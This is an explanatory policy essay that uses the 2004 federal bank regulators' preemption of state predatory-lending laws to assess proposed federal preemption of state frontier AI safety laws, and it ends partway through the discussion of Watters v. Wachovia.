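# What Federal Preemption of State Banking Protections Suggests for State Frontier AI Safety Laws

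## What federal preemption is and the forms it takes

In the United States, federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Since 2025, members of Congress have repeatedly proposed preempting state laws on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Opponents cite as a warning the federal bank regulators who overrode state laws against predatory mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis. Can anyone predict from earlier cases what would happen if the federal government overrode state AI safety laws?

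Some kinds of federal preemption leave a state nearly all its power, while others leave it none, so a bad experience with one kind may be poor evidence about another.

The AI laws at issue cover frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models. California and New York have such laws, and Illinois legislators passed a third in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, these laws apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. They address catastrophic risk, the danger that such a model causes mass casualties or very large property damage in a single incident, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon.

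### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to apply them regardless of their own state's law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts the cases that have arisen under the clause.

In express preemption, a federal statute explicitly overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states from passing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services.

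Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. A court infers that Congress left the states no room to regulate, either because the federal scheme is so thorough or because the federal interest is so strong. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not make foreigners register with the state, because Congress had already created a complete registration system. Field preemption invalidates even state laws that agree with the federal law.

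Conflict preemption applies when no one can comply with both a state law and a federal one. The Court's standard example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8%, since no avocado could satisfy both. A state law can also be preempted because it obstructs a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, reasoning that federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems.

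*Geier* also shows the limits of a savings clause, a provision listing the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. Under the car-safety statute's savings clause, meeting the federal standard did not excuse anyone from liability under common law, the body of law that judges make case by case. The Court relied on that clause in holding that Congress had not expressly preempted the suit, but then held that the suit was preempted as an obstacle to federal goals. Some justices, especially Clarence Thomas, would abandon obstacle preemption, but as of 2023 Adkins and colleagues considered this a minority view.

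Where a statute is unclear, courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. The protection this presumption offers a state AI law is limited, because the Supreme Court has applied it in some cases and ignored it in others. In 2016 the Court also suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law, as the federal AI bills would.

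Supporters of preemption generally argue that it gives companies that sell nationwide a single set of rules, written by specialists. Representative Scott Peters made the argument for uniform rules in support of a 2026 frontier AI bill, contrasting its standards with a fifty-state patchwork, in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Opponents answer that states can try out policies, are closer to their voters and, through their courts, can compensate people whom federal rules overlook. The legal scholar Roderick Hills, whom Adkins and colleagues quote, makes a less familiar argument that doesn't assume states regulate well. He thinks state regulation makes Congress a more honest and accountable regulator, and Congress loses that pressure if it can simply override state law.

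### One state rule under five federal designs

Federal law can displace a state law through express, field or conflict preemption. The consequences depend on what federal law puts in the state law's place. Suppose a state requires every large developer of frontier models to hire an outside auditor once a year to check its safety tests, and to send the auditor's report to the state attorney general.

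A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, so it would leave this rule fully in force. If Congress required developers to publish a summary of their safety tests, a developer in that state would have to meet both that requirement and the state's audit requirement. Several federal consumer statutes work this way. The statute on real-estate settlements, for instance, bars the federal regulator from treating a state law as inconsistent with it if the state law gives consumers more protection.

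A ceiling is a federal rule that states may not exceed. Congress often creates one by barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. With such a clause, the federal duty to publish a summary would preempt the state audit rule, even though a developer could easily comply with both. In 2012, a clause like this preempted a set of California slaughterhouse rules, although slaughterhouses could follow both state and federal law.

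How much the public loses under a federal ceiling depends on how strict the federal rules are. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that a June 2026 House draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." That description is fair for rules on how companies develop models, but the draft would itself require large developers to submit to an independent audit every six months. The invented state would lose its statute, but audits would happen twice as often. If the draft had required only a published summary, the audits would stop. Two later proposals also combine preemption with federal duties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a July House bill would bar new state obligations only in the functions that the bill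 itself covers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft with a federal duty of care.

Congress can also impose a ceiling with no federal rule beneath it, so that the audit duty disappears and nothing replaces it. The airline statute did this for fares, since the point of deregulation was that no government should set them. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, add two precedents from the early internet. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stopped states from keeping companies out of the telephone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act followed in 1998. They argue that such a law leaves no vacuum, because general state law on fraud, defective products and civil rights still applies. It does, but most of it operates after somebody has been harmed, and an audit is meant to come before.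 The precedents also concern fares, taxes and market entry, where the goal was to do without regulation, so a legislator could accept them and still doubt that they carry over to a safety rule.

A moratorium bans state rules for a set period. The one Frazier and Thierer defended would have stopped states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years and created no federal safety duties. The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Under that wording, the audit law would have stayed on the books, but states could not have enforced it until the ten years ended. The proposal had an exception for state laws that treat AI and comparable non-AI systems alike, and Frazier and Thierer advised states to write technology-neutral laws. That works well enough for discrimination in lending, where a bank can use older software to do the same job. But a frontier model has no obvious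 non-AI counterpart, so the exception probably would not have covered the audit law.

A moratorium can also come with a federal rule attached. The June 2026 House draft would have barred state laws on the development of AI models for three years while federal duties applied, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the main federal duties would also lapse after three years. The draft would not have barred state laws on what happens after a model's release. It would almost certainly have preempted a state requirement to audit the tests a developer runs while building a model, but a requirement to audit how a company offers its chatbot to the public would have had a better chance of surviving. The Future of Privacy Forum expects problems with state laws that cover both development and what happens after release.

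The last design bars state rules in general but allows waivers, meaning federal permission for a state to apply its own stricter rule. The model is the Clean Air Act, which forbids states to set emissions standards for new cars but lets California ask for permission to set its own. The audit rule would be void from the day the bar took effect and would become enforceable only if a federal agency approved it. Whether the state could enforce the rule would depend almost entirely on the grounds on which the agency may refuse a waiver and on whether a later administration can revoke it.

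### State and federal bank charters

The banking override did not reach every lender, because American banks can choose a federal or state charter. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption in the Dual Banking System* traces this arrangement to the Civil War, when Congress created national banks to help finance the Union and set up the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to charter and supervise them. Supporters expected every state bank to convert to a national charter. In 1865 Congress imposed a 10% tax on state banknotes to encourage them to do so, but state banks avoided the tax by issuing checks, and they have outnumbered national banks since 1895.

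A bank chooses its main regulator when it chooses its charter. The OCC regulates national banks, and a state agency regulates state banks, which the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also help supervise. State law still governs national banks' contracts, property and right to collect debts, but they are protected from state laws that "significantly interfere" with the powers Congress gave them, in the words of a 1996 Supreme Court decision. When federal regulators widened that protection, two lenders on the same street could face different mortgage rules. Economists later used that difference to measure the effects of the change.

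### Who writes the rule and who enforces it

The power to write a rule and the power to enforce it can go to different governments, so preemption can take away part of a state's authority and leave the rest.

National banks are the standard example. Federal law reserves visitorial powers over them, the authority to inspect a bank and enforce the law against it as its supervisor, largely to the federal government. In 2007, in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank*, the Supreme Court extended that shelter to operating subsidiaries, companies that a national bank owns and uses for business it could do itself, such as mortgage lending. States could no longer license or examine them. (Congress reversed the decision in 2010.)

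In 2005, New York's attorney general asked several national banks for unpublished lending data to find out whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. The OCC and a banking trade group argued that a state could not do this. The Court disagreed in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). It held that supervision, the general oversight of a bank's affairs, belonged to the federal regulator, but that a state enforcing its own valid law was not supervising the bank. Had the OCC won, New York's fair-lending laws would still have bound national banks, but the state would have lost most of its means of enforcing them against those banks.

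Congress can also write the rules and let states help enforce them. The June 2026 House draft would set federal rules for frontier AI, and DLA Piper reports that state attorneys general could in some circumstances sue for penalties alongside the U.S. Attorney General. Even a strict federal ceiling may leave states a role in enforcement. Adkins and colleagues describe decisions in which the Court let states enforce duties identical to the federal ones and give injured people a right to damages that federal law did not offer.

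For the hypothetical audit rule, losing the power to write the rule would affect a state differently from losing the power to enforce it. A state that could enforce a federal audit duty but not write its own would have no say over what auditors check, but it could still take a developer to court when the federal government preferred not to. If a state kept its statute but had to leave enforcement to a federal agency, the statute's effect would depend largely on the agency's willingness to enforce it.

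### Acts of Congress and agency readings of old statutes

Congress can preempt state law by passing a bill that does so, which is the approach of the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 described above. A federal agency can also preempt state law by interpreting an existing statute to displace state rules that nobody had in mind when Congress passed it. The banking override took this form in 2004, when the OCC read the National Bank Act of 1864 as freeing national banks from most state limits on mortgage terms.

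Whether Congress or an agency preempts state law affects who has to agree and what they can ask for in return. A bill needs majorities in both chambers, so members who dislike losing state laws can hold out for federal duties, a savings clause or an expiry date. The Senate's 99–1 vote shows how badly an override can do there when its supporters offer little in return. An agency has to take public comments and may have to defend its reading of the law in court, but it doesn't need a vote in Congress, and it can preempt state rules without writing equally strong ones of its own.

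After the financial crisis, Congress made it harder for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to preempt state consumer-finance laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires the OCC to support each finding of preemption with substantial evidence and to review it at least every five years. The Act also requires courts to give the OCC's view less deference than some had given it before. Because these limits apply to the OCC and bank law, they would not bind a federal agency that an AI statute put in charge of frontier models unless Congress included similar ones in that statute.

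## State predatory-lending laws and what they changed

Most of the anti-predatory-lending laws that the OCC overrode in 2004 were only a few years old. North Carolina passed the first modern one in 1999. By January 2004, 25 states had such laws, according to *Federal and State Agencies Face Challenges in Combating Predatory Lending* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Overriding an ineffective law does the public no harm, so the warning from banking depends partly on whether these laws worked.

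### What made a loan predatory

The laws dealt with subprime mortgages, the more expensive home loans that lenders offer to people with weak credit or low incomes. Lenders made $34 billion of these loans in 1994 and $213 billion in 2002 (Bagley 2004, *The Unwarranted Regulatory Preemption of Predatory Lending Laws*). Many of the loans went to people who could not have borrowed elsewhere. Nobody knew what share was abusive, and "predatory" had no agreed definition, so legislators targeted particular terms and practices.

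A prepayment penalty is a charge for paying a loan off early. A balloon payment is a lump sum due at the end of a loan because the monthly payments have not repaid the principal. Under negative amortization, the payments do not cover the interest, so the debt grows. Lenders could also finance their fees by adding them to the debt, which made a large fee easy to overlook. Some lenders refinanced the same borrower repeatedly to collect new fees, which critics call flipping. Others lent against the value of the house without asking whether the borrower could afford the payments.

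Some of these terms have legitimate uses. *The Impact of Local Predatory Lending Laws on the Flow of Subprime Credit* (Ho and Pennington-Cross, 2006) points out that prepayment penalties and balloon payments can lower the monthly payment and so help a borrower qualify.

A hypothetical loan shows how a prepayment penalty can trap a borrower. A homeowner refinances and receives $94,000. The lender adds $6,000 in fees, so she owes $100,000. At 11% interest over 30 years, she pays $952 a month. If she repays the loan within three years, she owes a penalty of 5% of the balance. After a year she still owes about $99,550, and a bank offers her 8%, which would cut her payment to about $730. But with the penalty, she needs roughly $104,500 to pay off the old loan. Her house is worth $112,000, and the bank will lend at most 90% of that, or $100,800. She doesn't have the other $3,700, so she keeps the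 old loan and pays an extra $222 a month for two more years, about $5,300 in all.

A less careful lender might refinance her loan anyway, adding the penalty and another $6,000 in fees to the debt. She would then owe about $110,500 on a house worth $112,000, although she had received $94,000 and already paid back more than $11,000.

A lender could profit from such a loan even if the borrower later defaulted, because it collected the fees at the start and had usually sold the loan by then. GAO reports an estimate that lenders sold 63% of new subprime loans in 2002 for securitization, in which a buyer pools thousands of mortgages and sells investors securities backed by the borrowers' payments.

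### Why the federal law covered so few loans

Congress had legislated against these practices in the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 (HOEPA). The act restricted balloon payments and prepayment penalties, banned negative amortization, and barred lenders from making a practice of ignoring whether borrowers could repay. It also let borrowers bring claims against whoever had bought their loan. These provisions applied only to loans whose price exceeded one of two thresholds.

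Under the version in force from 2002, HOEPA covered a first mortgage if its annual percentage rate, which includes most fees as well as interest, was more than 8 percentage points above the yield on comparable Treasury securities. It also covered a loan if the points and fees exceeded 8% of the amount borrowed. Home-equity lines of credit and loans to buy a home were exempt, whatever their rates or fees. *State and Local Anti-Predatory Lending Laws* (Bostic, Engel and colleagues, 2007) put the share of subprime mortgages the act covered at no more than 5%, and *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws* (2008), by the same team, lowered that figure to 1%.

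The statute would not have covered the invented loan. With Treasury yields at 6%, the interest trigger was 14%, and the loan's annual percentage rate is about 11.8%. Its fees are more than 6% of the money she received but below the 8% trigger. A lender who wanted to charge more could split the charges into separately named items that fell outside the statute's definition of fees. Bagley notes that flipping could also avoid the triggers, since each refinancing might fall just below them while the total ruined the borrower.

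Congress did not close these gaps during the subprime boom, and states and cities acted instead. Lenders' lobbyists then persuaded some state legislators to weaken or reject bills against predatory lending, according to McCoy and Engel's *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (2012).

### North Carolina's law of 1999

North Carolina kept HOEPA's interest trigger but lowered the fee trigger to 5% for most loans. On a loan above either trigger, lenders could not finance fees, require a balloon payment, let the debt grow through negative amortization, or lend without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. The borrower also had to see a financial counselor before signing.

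Other provisions applied whether or not a loan was high-cost. The law banned prepayment penalties on loans of up to $150,000. It barred lenders from refinancing a home loan unless the borrower got a "reasonable, tangible net benefit." It also barred them from financing single-premium credit life insurance, which pays off the mortgage if the borrower dies. Lenders had been adding the entire premium to the debt at the start.

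Either the penalty or the $6,000 in financed fees would have made the hypothetical loan illegal in North Carolina. But the state did not make loan buyers liable for the original lender's conduct.

### Georgia makes loan buyers liable

Georgia's Fair Lending Act of 2002 took its interest trigger from HOEPA but counted more charges as fees, so that lenders could not stay under the fee trigger by renaming them. A high-cost loan that refinanced a home loan less than five years old had to give the borrower a real benefit. A court would judge this case by case from the costs, the terms and the borrower's circumstances.

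Georgia's provision on loan buyers drew the most opposition. Ordinarily, someone who buys a mortgage in good faith is protected from most claims the borrower has against the original lender. A cheated borrower might therefore have a good claim against a small broker with no money and none against the investors collecting her payments. Georgia made the buyer of a high-cost loan subject to any claim or defense the borrower had against the lender. Supporters expected buyers to refuse suspect loans, leaving high-cost lending to larger institutions that could afford to keep the loans and had reputations to protect.

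This liability was difficult for loan buyers to manage because courts would judge flipping case by case. GAO found that buyers typically checked electronic data on a pool of loans and read a sample of the files. These checks might not reveal flipping or some excessive fees, so a buyer could complete them and still not know which loans a Georgia court would find unlawful.

Rating agencies had the same difficulty, because they had to estimate how much a pool of mortgages might lose and the original act set no clear limit on what a borrower could recover from a loan's buyer. In January 2003 Standard & Poor's announced that it would not rate securities containing loans covered by the act, and Moody's and Fitch soon imposed restrictions of their own. Without ratings, lenders could not easily sell Georgia loans to investors, and several left the market.

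In March 2003, five months after the act took effect, Georgia's legislature amended it to limit what borrowers could recover from loan buyers and to protect buyers who had taken reasonable care to avoid high-cost loans. GAO says Georgia repealed the liability provisions, but Bagley still cited buyer liability in the Georgia code in late 2004. Despite these changes, the OCC exempted national banks from the act in August 2003.

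Supporters of preemption can fairly say that one state's drafting disrupted a national market within months. Opponents can reply that Georgia's legislature corrected the mistake itself, five months before the OCC acted, and that New Jersey, New Mexico, New York and Massachusetts also passed laws making buyers liable. Later evidence suggests that the problem was Georgia's version more than buyer liability itself. In a 2008 study, Bostic and colleagues used 2005 lending data to model nine state laws with strict buyer liability, comparing each with Montana, which had no anti-predatory-lending law. They found no definite effect. The model predicted more subprime lending than in Montana under many of the laws and less under a few. These are modeled predictions rather than observations of what happened when a state changed its law, but investors did buy heavily in states with buyer liability until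 the subprime market collapsed in 2007.

### Fewer abusive terms or less credit?

Lenders objected mainly that the state laws would cut off legitimate loans as well as abusive ones, and early studies of North Carolina disagreed about whether that had happened. In *Regulation of Subprime Mortgage Products*, Elliehausen and Staten (2004) used records from nine large lenders in an industry association to compare counties in North Carolina with counties in South Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia. They found that lenders sharply restricted loans to riskier borrowers in North Carolina but not in the neighboring states. Subprime lending in North Carolina fell about 14% relative to the others. It fell among households with incomes of $50,000 or less and rose among richer ones. They concluded that the law had raised lenders' costs and that lenders had rationed credit in response.

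However, the study's records end on June 30, 2000, the day before most of the law's restrictions took effect. Lenders may have reduced their lending early, but the study cannot show how the market settled once the law applied in full. South Carolina and Virginia also limited prepayment penalties for at least part of the period, so they are poor examples of states without a law.

Roberto Quercia, Michael Stegman and Walter Davis, of the University of North Carolina, studied 640,000 loans in North Carolina and neighboring states, using data through the third quarter of 2002. They too found that subprime lending fell in North Carolina, by 17%, but loans with at least one predatory feature accounted for almost 90% of the decline. The number of refinancings with prepayment penalties lasting three years or more fell by 72% in North Carolina but rose in neighboring states. Loans to North Carolina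 borrowers with credit scores below 580, the riskiest group, grew by 31%, about as fast as in neighboring states.

Litan (2003), in *North Carolina's Anti-Predatory Lending Law*, objected that these data covered only securitized loans. Nationally, subprime lending grew by 33% between 1999 and 2002, while securitized subprime lending grew by 121%, so a count of securitized loans could rise even where lending did not. This seriously weakens the 31% figure. It weakens the 72% fall less, because the growth of securitization should have increased the number of loans counted, as it may have done in the neighboring states. Lenders might have kept making North Carolina loans with long penalties after investors stopped buying them, but for loans of up to $150,000 that would generally have been illegal.

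Bostic and colleagues, reviewing the early research, describe a study by Burnett, Finkel and Kaul in which North Carolina's lenders rejected a smaller share of applicants than lenders in South Carolina and Tennessee. Credit rationing would be expected to increase rejections, but lending had fallen because fewer people applied. Lenders could have been marketing less aggressively or discouraging weak applicants before they applied.

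Ho and Pennington-Cross tested whether North Carolina was typical. They studied ten state laws, including North Carolina's and Georgia's, using federal records from the year before and the year after each law took effect. To keep local economies similar, they looked only at counties along the border between a state with a new law and a state without one. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change on one side of the border with the change on the other. If the rejection rate fell by 7 percentage points where the law applied and by 2 points across the border, they would attribute the 5-point difference to the law.

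The study found no measurable change under the average law in subprime loans as a share of all home loans made. The subprime share of applications fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 20.5%, and the rejection rate for subprime applications fell by 5.1 points, from 42.9%. The records did not include credit scores, so the study cannot rule out a change in the mix of borrowers.

The average combines two opposite effects. Ho and Pennington-Cross scored each law on its coverage (how many loans it reached) and its restrictions (what it banned). A law with restrictions one standard deviation stricter than average cut the subprime share of new loans by 2.2 percentage points, while a law with coverage one standard deviation broader raised it by 3.5 points. Both changes are large, since subprime loans were only 9.7% of the total. The increase suggests that some creditworthy people had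 been avoiding subprime lenders for fear of being cheated, and became willing to apply once a law covered their loans.

In their 2007 study, Bostic and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2004 and 2005 with a fuller reading of the statutes, and counted 41 jurisdictions with some relevant law. The typical law again had no measurable effect on how many subprime loans lenders made. Stricter restrictions lowered the odds that a loan was subprime by 9%, and broader coverage raised them by 11%. The team also scored enforcement, including whether borrowers could sue lenders and loan buyers. Stronger enforcement had no measurable link to lending in 2004 and was associated with slightly more subprime lending in 2005. This study is weaker than the earlier one in that it compares neighboring states in the same year and leaves out any state whose law changed that year, so it cannot compare lending before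 and after a law took effect. By then, the OCC had also exempted national banks from the state laws.

So the better-designed studies give little evidence that a typical state law sharply reduced lending, although a strict law with narrow coverage could reduce it. The evidence that the laws reduced abusive terms is consistent but comes from weaker data. Besides the North Carolina study, it rests largely on work by Li and Ernst (2006) for the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group that favored the laws. They studied securitized loans from across the country and found that loans in states with strong laws had fewer abusive terms and about the same interest rates or lower. They found less lending only in Georgia and New Jersey. Ho and Pennington-Cross, in *Predatory Lending Laws and the Cost of Credit*, found at most a modest increase in borrowing costs.

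Even where lending fell, these data don't show whether the lost loans would have helped the borrowers. A refinancing that would only have produced more fees counts as lost credit in the statistics, though the homeowner is better off without it.

Some laws probably changed little because they covered so few loans. Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky and Nevada copied HOEPA's price triggers in their newer laws, so those triggers covered few loans that the federal act did not. Where states set lower triggers, lenders could avoid them by offering adjustable-rate loans with a low rate for the first few years. The official formula for the annual percentage rate blended that teaser rate with the later, higher one, so the result could stay under the trigger even if the loan eventually became very expensive. Adjustable-rate loans made up 79% of non-prime lending in 2005. Bostic and colleagues could not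 tell how much of this was evasion, but such loans also spread in lightly regulated states, where lenders had little to evade.

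## How federal regulators overrode the state lending laws

By the time North Carolina, Georgia and other states began restricting predatory loans, most states had lost the power to cap mortgage interest rates, which had been their most direct control over mortgages. Congress took that power away in 1980 and passed a second statute in 1982. Between 1996 and 2004, two federal agencies relied on existing statutes to go much further in overriding state lending laws.

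### Congress lifts state limits on rates and loan types

By 1980 inflation had pushed market interest rates above the ceilings that many states set for home loans, so lenders there could not lend at a profit. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 removed state ceilings on first-mortgage interest rates. The Alternative Mortgage Transaction Parity Act of 1982 let state-regulated lenders, including nonbank mortgage companies, offer adjustable-rate and other unconventional loans under federal rules even where state law forbade them. Both acts gave states about three years to opt out, and most did not.

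These acts applied to almost every kind of mortgage lender, while the later agency rules protected only lenders with a federal charter and their subsidiaries. The 1980 act also helps explain the form of the later state laws. A state that could no longer cap loan prices could still attach conditions to expensive loans, as North Carolina and Georgia did with their price triggers.

The 1982 act also weakened state limits on prepayment penalties. In 1996 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised federal savings institutions, or thrifts, let nonbank lenders rely on the act to charge these penalties on adjustable-rate loans despite state bans. The OTS withdrew that permission in a rule that took effect in July 2003.

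### The thrift regulator claims the whole field

The OTS made a much broader claim for federal thrifts themselves, declaring in a 1996 regulation that it "occupies the entire field" of regulating their lending. Because this was field preemption, thrifts did not have to show that a state law caused them any difficulty. The OTS left general state contract, property, tort and criminal laws in force if they affected lending only incidentally.

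The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had a strong precedent for preempting state law. California had limited lenders' use of due-on-sale clauses, which require a borrower to repay the whole loan when the house is sold, but a federal board's regulation let federal thrifts enforce them. In *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982), the Supreme Court sided with the board, concluding that Congress wanted the board, rather than each state, to decide what counted as good practice for federal thrifts. *Preemption of State Law for National Banks and Their Subsidiaries* (Murphy, 2004), a report for Congress, described the OTS's power to preempt as well established.

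Georgia's Fair Lending Act took effect in October 2002. By January 2003 the OTS had exempted federal thrifts from it, according to CU Times' *OCC Preempts Georgia Predatory Lending Law, Proposes Preemption Clarifying Rule* (2003). National banks in Georgia still had to comply with the law.

### The OCC's Georgia order

In February 2003 National City, an Ohio banking group, asked the OCC for the same exemption. Inside Mortgage Finance's *OCC Weighing Preemption of Georgia's Fair Lending Act* reported that the bank complained in its letter about the act's effect on First Franklin, its subprime lending subsidiary. The OCC took public comments and issued its order at the end of July.

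In its order, the OCC went through the Georgia act provision by provision, as Murphy describes. It held that its existing rules already displaced the limits on prepayment fees and the borrower's right to cure a default. It relied on the National Bank Act to override the limits on interest and other fees. No federal rule directly contradicted most of the remaining provisions, including the restrictions on refinancing, the counseling requirement and the restriction on financing credit insurance. For those, the OCC reasoned from general principles of preemption that Georgia could not restrict a lending power Congress had granted.

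National City had made the request, but the order covered all national banks and their operating subsidiaries. A few days later, Georgia's banking commissioner, Sorrell, told the state's own banks in *Declaratory Ruling* (2003) that the authorized federal agency had preempted the act for their national competitors.

Such an order can also loosen the rules for banks that the OCC does not supervise. The Congressional Research Service notes that many states have "wild card" statutes, which give state banks the same powers as national banks. Some of these statutes override conflicting state law. In those states, a federal exemption for national banks may also apply to state banks.

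### The two rules of January 2004

The Georgia order dealt with one state's law. In January 2004 the OCC replaced this approach with general rules that covered all the states.

The first rule, the OCC's *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), listed the types of state law that did and did not apply to national banks. It displaced state laws if they would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a bank's full use of its federal powers. For home loans, these included licensing requirements, limits on loan size relative to the value of the house, rules on repayment schedules and balloon payments, and required disclosures.

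The rule generally did not preempt state laws on contracts, torts, crimes, debt collection, property transfers, taxation and zoning if they affected a bank's lending only incidentally. A borrower could therefore still sue a national bank for fraud under state law, but usually could not rely on a state statute that banned a particular loan term, because such a ban directly limited lending.

The OCC's test was broader than the one the Supreme Court had used in *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), which asked whether a state law would "prevent or significantly interfere with" a national bank's powers. For example, Georgia's requirement that some borrowers see a counselor plainly set a condition on lending, but it was debatable whether an hour with a counselor significantly interfered with lending. The OCC answered that the Court had used several formulas and had never made one of them exclusive.

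Murphy reports that the agency received about 2,600 comments. After objections from state officials, members of Congress and consumer groups, it decided against claiming the whole field as the OTS had, and it slightly reworded its test. These changes made little practical difference for mortgages, because the list of displaced laws covered nearly everything an anti-predatory-lending law would contain.

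The OCC's legal authority came mainly from a provision that lets national banks make real-estate loans subject to whatever restrictions the Comptroller sets. The Center for Responsible Lending disputed the OCC's reading of that provision. But a federal appeals court had already accepted the provision as authority for an OCC rule that displaced state limits on adjustable-rate mortgages.

The second rule, on visitorial powers, barred state officials from examining national banks, demanding their records or bringing enforcement actions against them, except where federal law allowed it. This stopped state officials from enforcing the state laws that still applied to national banks under the first rule.

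### What the OCC put in place of the state laws

The OCC set its own limits on national banks in place of the state laws it overrode. Its rule barred them from making a consumer loan based mainly on what the collateral would fetch in foreclosure, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. It also barred unfair or deceptive practices, using the standard in the Federal Trade Commission Act. The table compares these provisions with North Carolina's law.

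| Term or practice | North Carolina's law of 1999 | OCC rule of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring ability to repay | Banned on high-cost loans | Banned on all consumer loans if the bank relied mainly on foreclosure value |
| Prepayment penalties | Banned on loans up to $150,000 | No specific limit |
| Balloon payments and negative amortization | Banned on high-cost loans | No specific limit |
| Adding fees to the debt | Banned on high-cost loans | No specific limit |
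| Repeated refinancing | Borrower had to gain a real benefit | Banned only if unfair or deceptive |
| Counseling | Required before a high-cost loan | Not required |
| Who could enforce it | State officials and borrowers | The OCC |

The federal standard was better in one respect, because it had no price trigger. A lender could not escape it by keeping fees just under a threshold or offering a low teaser rate.

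On specific terms, however, the OCC's rule was much weaker. North Carolina banned the 11% loan held by the hypothetical homeowner in the previous section, who could not afford the penalty for leaving it. Under the OCC's rule, a national bank could generally make that loan because she could manage the $952 a month, provided the bank did not deceive her or treat her unfairly. The foreclosure-value standard also suited an older kind of abuse, in which the lender expected to take the house. A lender that collected its fees and sold the loan within weeks could argue that it was not relying on foreclosure.

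National banks were still subject to federal consumer statutes such as the Truth in Lending Act and HOEPA, the 1994 law on high-cost loans, as the OCC (2005) pointed out in guidelines on home lending. The OCC also used the guidelines to warn banks against repeated refinancing and urge special care with prepayment penalties for subprime borrowers. The guidelines narrowed the gap with the state laws somewhat, but they were largely advice on good practice, and borrowers could not sue banks for breaching them.

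The OCC had taken few public enforcement actions over mortgages. Its best-known consumer case was about credit cards. In 2000, Providian National Bank agreed to repay customers at least $300 million, after an investigation started by San Francisco's district attorney. In November 2003, the OCC made Clear Lake National Bank, a small bank in Texas, compensate about 30 borrowers for abusive home-equity loans. State officials recovered far more from mortgage lenders that were not national banks. Household International agreed in 2002 to pay up to $484 million, and Ameriquest agreed in 2006 to pay $325 million.

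The OCC said that predatory lending was rare among national banks, which would explain the small number of cases. Bank examiners also correct many problems privately, so a count of public orders understates their work. But because that work was confidential, outsiders could not tell whether the OCC had found little abuse or had not looked hard for it.

### Why the OCC acted and why states objected

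The OCC (2004) said its rules would let national banks plan predictably and operate efficiently, and would put them on the same footing as federal thrifts. A bank lending in 30 states might otherwise need 30 versions of its contracts, training and software, and would pass on at least part of the cost to borrowers. The agency also argued that federal examiners, in regular contact with a bank, can stop abuse without restricting legitimate loans. Comptroller John Hawke said in an OCC announcement (2003) that the agency had found "a better way to combat abusive lending practices." He invited state regulators to adopt similar standards.

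Hawke's objection to fixed rules was reasonable, since the price triggers in some state laws missed abusive loans and could catch acceptable ones. But he could have kept the OCC's flexible standard as a floor and let states add their own bans. The case for overriding state laws rests on uniformity. It is strongest where states require different paperwork and weaker where a state bans a particular penalty, because a national lender can comply by leaving that penalty out of its loans.

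State officials objected that the OCC had gone beyond both the Supreme Court's test and anything Congress had approved. Critics also argued that the agency had a financial interest in the outcome. The OCC funds itself with fees from the banks it supervises, and larger banks pay more. Banks can switch between state and national charters, so the OCC gains income when a large state bank converts and loses it when a national bank leaves. The OCC could offer banks exemption from state law, which a state could not match. Hawke told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2002 that preemption was an advantage of the national charter and that he was not ashamed to promote it.

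The Congressional Research Service records that JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, two of the largest state banks, switched from New York charters to national ones in 2004, the year the rules took effect. The timing fits the critics' account but doesn't prove it. JPMorgan merged that year with Bank One, whose main bank already had a national charter, and any bank operating in many states might want a single regulator. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved its bank from the OCC to the OTS. Both agencies already shielded the lenders they supervised from state lending laws, so preemption doesn't explain the move, but the move does show that a large lender could choose between federal supervisors.

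Economists and lawyers disagree about whether such competition is harmful. Its defenders argue that a regulator without rivals becomes rigid and unimaginative. Critics speak of "competition in laxity," in which agencies attract banks by regulating them less strictly. Borrowers have no comparable choice, because they rarely pick a lender for its regulator and do not pay the agency's fees. The conversions and Hawke's remark show that the OCC knew it had an incentive to preempt, but not that it would have decided differently without that incentive.

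### *Watters* and *Cuomo*

Many banks ran their mortgage business through separate companies, and Michigan challenged the OCC over one of them, Wachovia Mortgage. The state-chartered company was registered in Michigan until 2003, when it became an operating subsidiary of Wachovia Bank, a national bank, and gave up its registration. Linda Watters, the state's financial regulator, told the company it could no longer make mortgage loans in Michigan.

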